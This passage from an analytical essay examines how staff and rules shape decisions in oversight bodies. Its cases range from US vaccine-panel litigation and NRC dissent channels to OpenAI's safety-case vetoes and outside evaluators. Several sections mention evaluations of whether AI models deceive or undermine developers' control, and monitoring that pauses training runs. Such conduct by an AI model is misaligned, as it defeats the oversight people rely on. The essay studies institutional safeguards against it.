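The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the memo, the appointments of 13 of the 15 members and the committee's votes. According to the government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), he reviewed each member's qualifications and suspended votes from three meetings. In this preliminary ruling, he found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the government had broken the law. Murphy wrote that such decisions had historically followed "a method scientific in nature" and that the government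 had disregarded it.

The government appealed only against the suspension of the members, leaving the suspension of the votes and the January memo unchallenged, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained his legal authority for suspending the members. President Trump later signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

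None of these rulings depended on who had presented the evidence. The law requires a balanced committee, and Murphy objected to how Kennedy had chosen members and to decisions that skipped the required procedure. A committee with qualified, properly appointed members and very little staff support might have passed the same legal test.

### Separating the members from the staff

To learn what the staff's work contributed, we would want to see how the earlier members decided without it and how the new members decided with it, but the record has few examples of either.

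| | Usual staff work | Reduced staff work |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier members | the meetings before June 2025 | did not happen |
| Kennedy's appointees | some subjects in June 2025 | thimerosal in June 2025, and much of the later work |

At the June meeting, staff presented evidence prepared in the usual way on a new antibody that protects infants against RSV, a common lung infection. The new members followed the conventional advice and voted 5–2 to recommend it. On thimerosal, they heard an outside speaker, the staff paper was gone, and they changed the existing policy. This difference is only weak evidence that staff influenced the votes, because officials did not pick the two subjects at random. Kennedy had written a book against thimerosal, and he chose members who were likely to share some of his doubts. They might have changed the thimerosal policy even after reading the staff's paper,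 and two of them opposed the antibody despite the usual preparation.

For the same reason, the new committee's other votes are weak evidence of staff influence. Policy changed after staff did less, but this may be because the old members had agreed with the staff and the new ones did not, as in the like-minded board with its 90 shared views. That explanation is at least as likely as staff having determined policy for years. The case is stronger evidence of a superior's power. Kennedy changed the committee's direction within weeks because he could replace its members, despite the staff's expertise and long experience.

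Losing the committee altogether has had a clearer effect. ACIP has not met since the March ruling. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a meeting of infectious disease specialists that this had left no way to make several decisions, including whether to recommend an extra early dose of measles vaccine during an outbreak. The specialists' society is one of the plaintiffs, but the government made much the same complaint in court, arguing that the order had stopped the committee from working. CDC scientists can still review evidence and draft proposals, but those proposals cannot become ACIP recommendations without a committee to vote on them.

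The government is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. A new committee with the old staff arrangements would help fill the gap in the table. The comparison would still be imperfect because, according to IDSA Reporter, a charter issued in June 2026 narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines.

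## Rules that limit staff influence and rules that protect it

Rules for preparing decisions can aim to keep staff from steering a decision body or to keep superiors from silencing staff. These aims can conflict. If a laboratory requires an executive to approve every evaluation report before the safety committee sees it, a tester will find it harder to slant the report, but the executive will find it easier to remove the tester's warning. Sending reports to the committee unedited prevents anyone from removing the warning but also leaves any slant uncorrected.

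| Rule | Stage it acts on | Does it limit staff? | Does it protect staff? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members can add items and amend | agenda, options | yes | a little | meeting time |
| A rival analysis | options, evidence | yes, if the rival wants something different | yes, if both papers reach the members | extra work |
| Thresholds fixed before results | evidence | only once the tests are written | yes | missed dangers that nobody listed |
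| Outside reviewers | evidence | yes | yes, if they can reach the board | confidentiality |
| Published drafts and dissents | drafting, records | yes | yes | less frank discussion |
| A secretariat separate from its host | agenda, drafting | limits the host more than the staff | yes | less money and information |
| A formal channel for dissent | before or after the decision | no | yes | delay |

### Rights to amend and rival analyses

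In the earlier example about strictness, a right to amend took away the proposer's advantage. A right to add agenda items, such as the EU AI Board's three-state rule, also makes it harder for staff to keep a matter off the agenda.

The right to add agenda items and the right to amend both take up meeting time. A committee that meets for two hours and spends 20 minutes on each item can deal with six. If each of its 12 members adds one, six items have to wait, and whoever decides the order regains control of the agenda. Members also need someone to draft their amendments. Lending each member an engineer from outside the evaluation team for a few hours a month might help more than strengthening the right to amend.

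A rival analysis gives members a second view of the options and the evidence. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between interested parties can bring out the relevant facts even when the decision maker is unsophisticated. But the parties' interests must be sufficiently opposed, and they must know the facts and be able to prove them. Eavey's experiments with duplicated bureaus also suggest that competition helps. A laboratory might pair a cautious evaluator with an impatient product manager and let both see the raw results.

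Besides the extra work, rivalry can polarise a meeting, as Dickson and colleagues thought the FDA's conflicting reviews of aducanumab had done.

### Vetoes over training runs

OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, combine a rival analysis with vetoes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, while the debate about using them for frontier AI is still new. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

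卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure in detail. The safety case for a run covers the training itself, the isolation of the model and the monitoring of its behaviour. Another team member then writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders review the case, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The company's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

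The dissent report partly serves both aims. It limits the influence of the people who wrote the safety case, and it protects the dissenter, because finding fault is her assignment and not a sign of disloyalty. The protection is weaker if the manager of the training team picks the dissenter and sets her pay.

The value of giving several reviewers a veto depends on how often they make mistakes. Suppose three reviewers judge each run independently, and each misses 20% of unsafe runs and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. All three miss an unsafe run 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a safe run goes ahead only if none of them objects, which happens 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so they stop 27% of safe runs.

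| Rule for stopping a run | Unsafe runs that go ahead | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| one reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| any one of three can stop it | 0.8% | 27% |
| two of three must object | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| all three must object | 49% | 0.1% |

A majority rule approves fewer unsafe runs and stops fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. If 50 of 1,000 proposed runs are unsafe, letting any one reviewer veto a run would catch about five more unsafe runs than a majority rule, but would also stop about 230 more safe ones. Vetoes could still be worthwhile, since a stopped run may need only a week of repairs, while an unsafe one could lead to another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

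The 0.8% figure assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, but they all read the same safety case. Suppose the case leaves out the danger in 10% of unsafe runs, so that no reviewer can notice it. The three reviewers then miss all of those runs and 0.8% of the rest, or 10.7% in total. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same case lowers this only to 10.1%. If whoever writes the dissent report instead finds half of the omitted dangers by going through the raw records, the three reviewers miss 5.8%.

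The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 shows that this can happen. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the dangers that destroyed it. Three organisations had a chance to object: the manufacturer, which wrote the case; a second company, which acted as independent adviser but did not properly check the manufacturer's work; and the defence ministry team responsible for the result. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

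IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the senior OpenAI leaders responsible for a training run, such as the head of research, must answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but it also means someone with a veto may be judging their own project.

Under another of the guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it in time. Staff who monitor the model therefore don't have to persuade a busy executive to stop the run, although false alarms could interrupt a good deal of useful work.

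### Thresholds fixed in advance

The best evidence that thresholds fixed in advance bind both staff and their superiors comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials, funded by a US government institute, of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 57% found a significant benefit. From 2000 researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 8% of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit. Treatments and rival therapies also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

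A company can still change the rule. METR found that early laboratory policies set conditions in advance for halting development, but the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made their promises conditional on what competitors did. A laboratory keeps its own record of such changes, whereas a medical researcher who changes a study's main outcome halfway through leaves a visible trace in a public register that someone else runs. Thresholds would bind companies more firmly if an outside body had to agree to any change made between the start of testing and the release decision.

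Even a fixed threshold doesn't help with a danger that nobody has listed, as OpenAI found with sycophancy.

### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can check whether staff have left something out or superiors have removed something. Her effectiveness depends largely on what she can see and whom she can tell. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warns that such reviews may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

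Apollo's own terms with OpenAI, agreed in November 2026, are a useful example. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions on what Apollo may publish:

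- OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- Apollo can explain how redactions, or a refusal to confirm something, limit its conclusions.

The third condition lets Apollo's readers know that something is missing, as METR's table of redacted evidence did at Anthropic. The second condition is a problem for staff whose concerns aren't written down. If an evaluator tells Apollo in conversation that a test felt wrong, the public may never learn of it unless her employer agrees.

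Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. A second group, Transluce, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That may be enough time to find a gap in the tests but is probably too short to fill it.

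These disputes mostly concern what the public can read. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to keep evidence from competitors, but not from the company's own directors. Reviewers could therefore send the board a complete report while the public gets a redacted one. The Challenger engineers' objection was stopped partway up the chain of command. A direct route to the board would prevent this, though it would create some friction with the executives it bypasses.

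### Published records and separate secretariats

Publishing agendas, drafts and minority statements lets outsiders compare what staff proposed with the final result. It also protects staff, because a superior who removes a finding leaves evidence. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed how other organisations handle dissent and reported that the FDA's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. An FDA official who decides against a recommendation must also write a memo explaining why. The survey results are modest evidence, since they measure how staff feel about the process, not whether it improves decisions.

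Openness can make people less frank, as it did at the Federal Reserve. A laboratory could reduce this effect by publishing the options and any formal dissents soon after a decision, while keeping the discussion private.

Separating a secretariat from its host office addresses a different risk, that staff will serve the organisation that employs them instead of the body they support. Critics of the UN panel who wanted a firewall were concerned about this risk. The EU already has such a rule for the European Data Protection Board. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a separate EU authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, provides the Board's secretariat, but the secretariat takes instructions only from the Board's chair, and its staff have separate reporting lines from the Supervisor's other employees. The AI Board could adopt a similar rule, although the AI Act would probably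 have to change first.

Separating a secretariat from a larger office does little to stop its staff from pursuing their own views. They may even have more freedom to do so once they no longer answer to that office, though they may also find it harder to get information and money from it.

### Dissent channels at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC has two formal channels for staff who disagree with their superiors. Employees who help to write or review a draft can file a non-concurrence. They get a formal written response, and the NRC intends managers to hear the objection before making a final decision. Employees can also file a differing professional opinion, anonymously if they wish, to challenge a position the agency has already taken. A panel reviews it, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top official. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission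 Stories #194* explains that an employee dissatisfied with the response to a non-concurrence can then file a differing professional opinion.

Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and refused to concur with the agency's handling of newly discovered earthquake risks there. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that it could withstand such earthquakes. The agency rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September, but it gave him a reasoned answer that the public could read.

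When the NRC's *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions* first set out the idea, it called speaking up "not only the right but the duty" of employees and promised protection from retaliation. Many employees have not felt protected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys of the NRC's staff:

- In 2015, 13% said that fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of the law. The share had risen every year since 2010.
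- Only 15% would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion.
- 53% thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence to raise one.

The Union campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation and chose figures that support its case. The questions also differ, so one answer can't simply be subtracted from another. Still, far more people were unwilling to file a differing professional opinion than reported a fear of reprisal. Some of those unwilling to file may have thought that the process would take too long or change nothing.

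People who did use the channel reported worse experiences. Renee Pedersen, a former manager of both programmes, studied reprisals at the agency, and an unredacted copy of her study became public. It included a 2016 survey of people who had used the differing-opinion programme. According to Utility Dive, everyone who responded felt excluded from work activities and passed over for promotion. People with a grievance may have been the most likely to respond, and an employee who has lost an argument may see a reprisal where there was none. But colleagues deciding whether to object will hear these stories even if they aren't typical. The NRC later revised its non-concurrence directive, partly in response to surveys and the reprisal study.

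Harrison's review for the NRC collected more than 400 concerns about the two channels. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to check the other concerns. The review also warned against judging a channel by how many people use it, because employees who don't object may be content, may have settled their differences informally, or may be afraid.

The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the channels were worth having even if they never changed a decision, because they let staff express their views and get a formal response. That is a reasonable way to treat employees, but a decision body would want more from a channel. The interviewees also opposed restricting who could object, but preferred to spend less effort on minor issues. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) has since recommended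 faster handling, clearer accountability and "off-ramps" for settling differences without escalation. An off-ramp saves time, but a manager could also use it to stop an objection before it reaches anyone who might agree.

Non-concurrence suits an AI laboratory better than a differing professional opinion because it is faster. Peck waited 14 months for the final answer to his differing professional opinion, and a laboratory might replace the disputed model in that time. An evaluator could write a non-concurrence in a few hours and attach it to a report before the safety committee meets, though this works only if nobody can remove it.

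### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dissent channel also depends on who can dismiss the people who use it. On 1 October 2026, three days after OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. One, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its work on safety cases. The others, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

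OpenAI and the dismissed staff give different reasons for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

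In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They argued that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A laboratory must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have legal or personal reasons for not explaining itself. The three dismissed employees also have an obvious interest in being believed. But the remaining employees can't tell who is right either, and if they don't know which conduct led to the dismissals, the cautious course is to say less to evaluators like METR, even if OpenAI never intended this.

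Clear rules on outside contacts would help, and so would a check on dismissals. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, recommends such a check for the executive in charge of monitoring a bank's risks. Under its 2015 principles, the board or its risk committee should approve that person's removal, and the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A laboratory could require its board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of senior evaluators. The laboratory could still dismiss them for leaking, but someone outside the chain of command would see the evidence first.

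### Who should have the last word

The Future of Life Institute proposes that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also recommends measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and a commitment to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. Seven experts graded AI companies for the institute's index and gave OpenAI a C overall. The proposal to end the override rests on their judgement. Outsiders have no way to count the overrides that went wrong.

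*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's rules, proposed something similar. Four groups would have to approve a risky deployment, and each would have a "big red button" for emergencies. It argues that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, where the engineers could only advise. That is plausible, but Thiokol as a company came close to having a veto, and its managers gave way when NASA questioned their advice. A veto protects an objection only if the veto holders can withstand that kind of pressure. If OpenAI's leadership lost its power to override, it could still appoint members who were unlikely to object.

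There is also a good case for keeping an override. The chief executive answers to the board, the courts and regulators for a release, while the public may not know who sits on the Group. When the nuclear commissioners rejected their staff's advice on filtered vents, people who disagreed knew whom to blame, and elected politicians had chosen those commissioners. An override also lets a company act quickly. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a model already in use, the company may need to release the corrected version before a divided Group can agree that it is safe.

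An override can also make a decision stricter, as overrides usually did in the FDA meetings that Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined. If OpenAI's leadership always had to follow the Group's advice, it could not hold back a model that worried the chief executive but not the Group.

A one-way rule would keep most of these advantages. Leadership could be stricter than the Group without asking anyone, but would need the board's approval to be laxer. The board would have a short deadline to decide, so that an urgent fix would not have to wait for its next meeting. If a company made 20 major releases a year, all safe, and the Group wrongly objected to 10% of them, the directors would have about two extra decisions a year. They would need to read the Group's objections in its own words, because otherwise they would hear about the disagreement only from the executives asking to overrule the Group.
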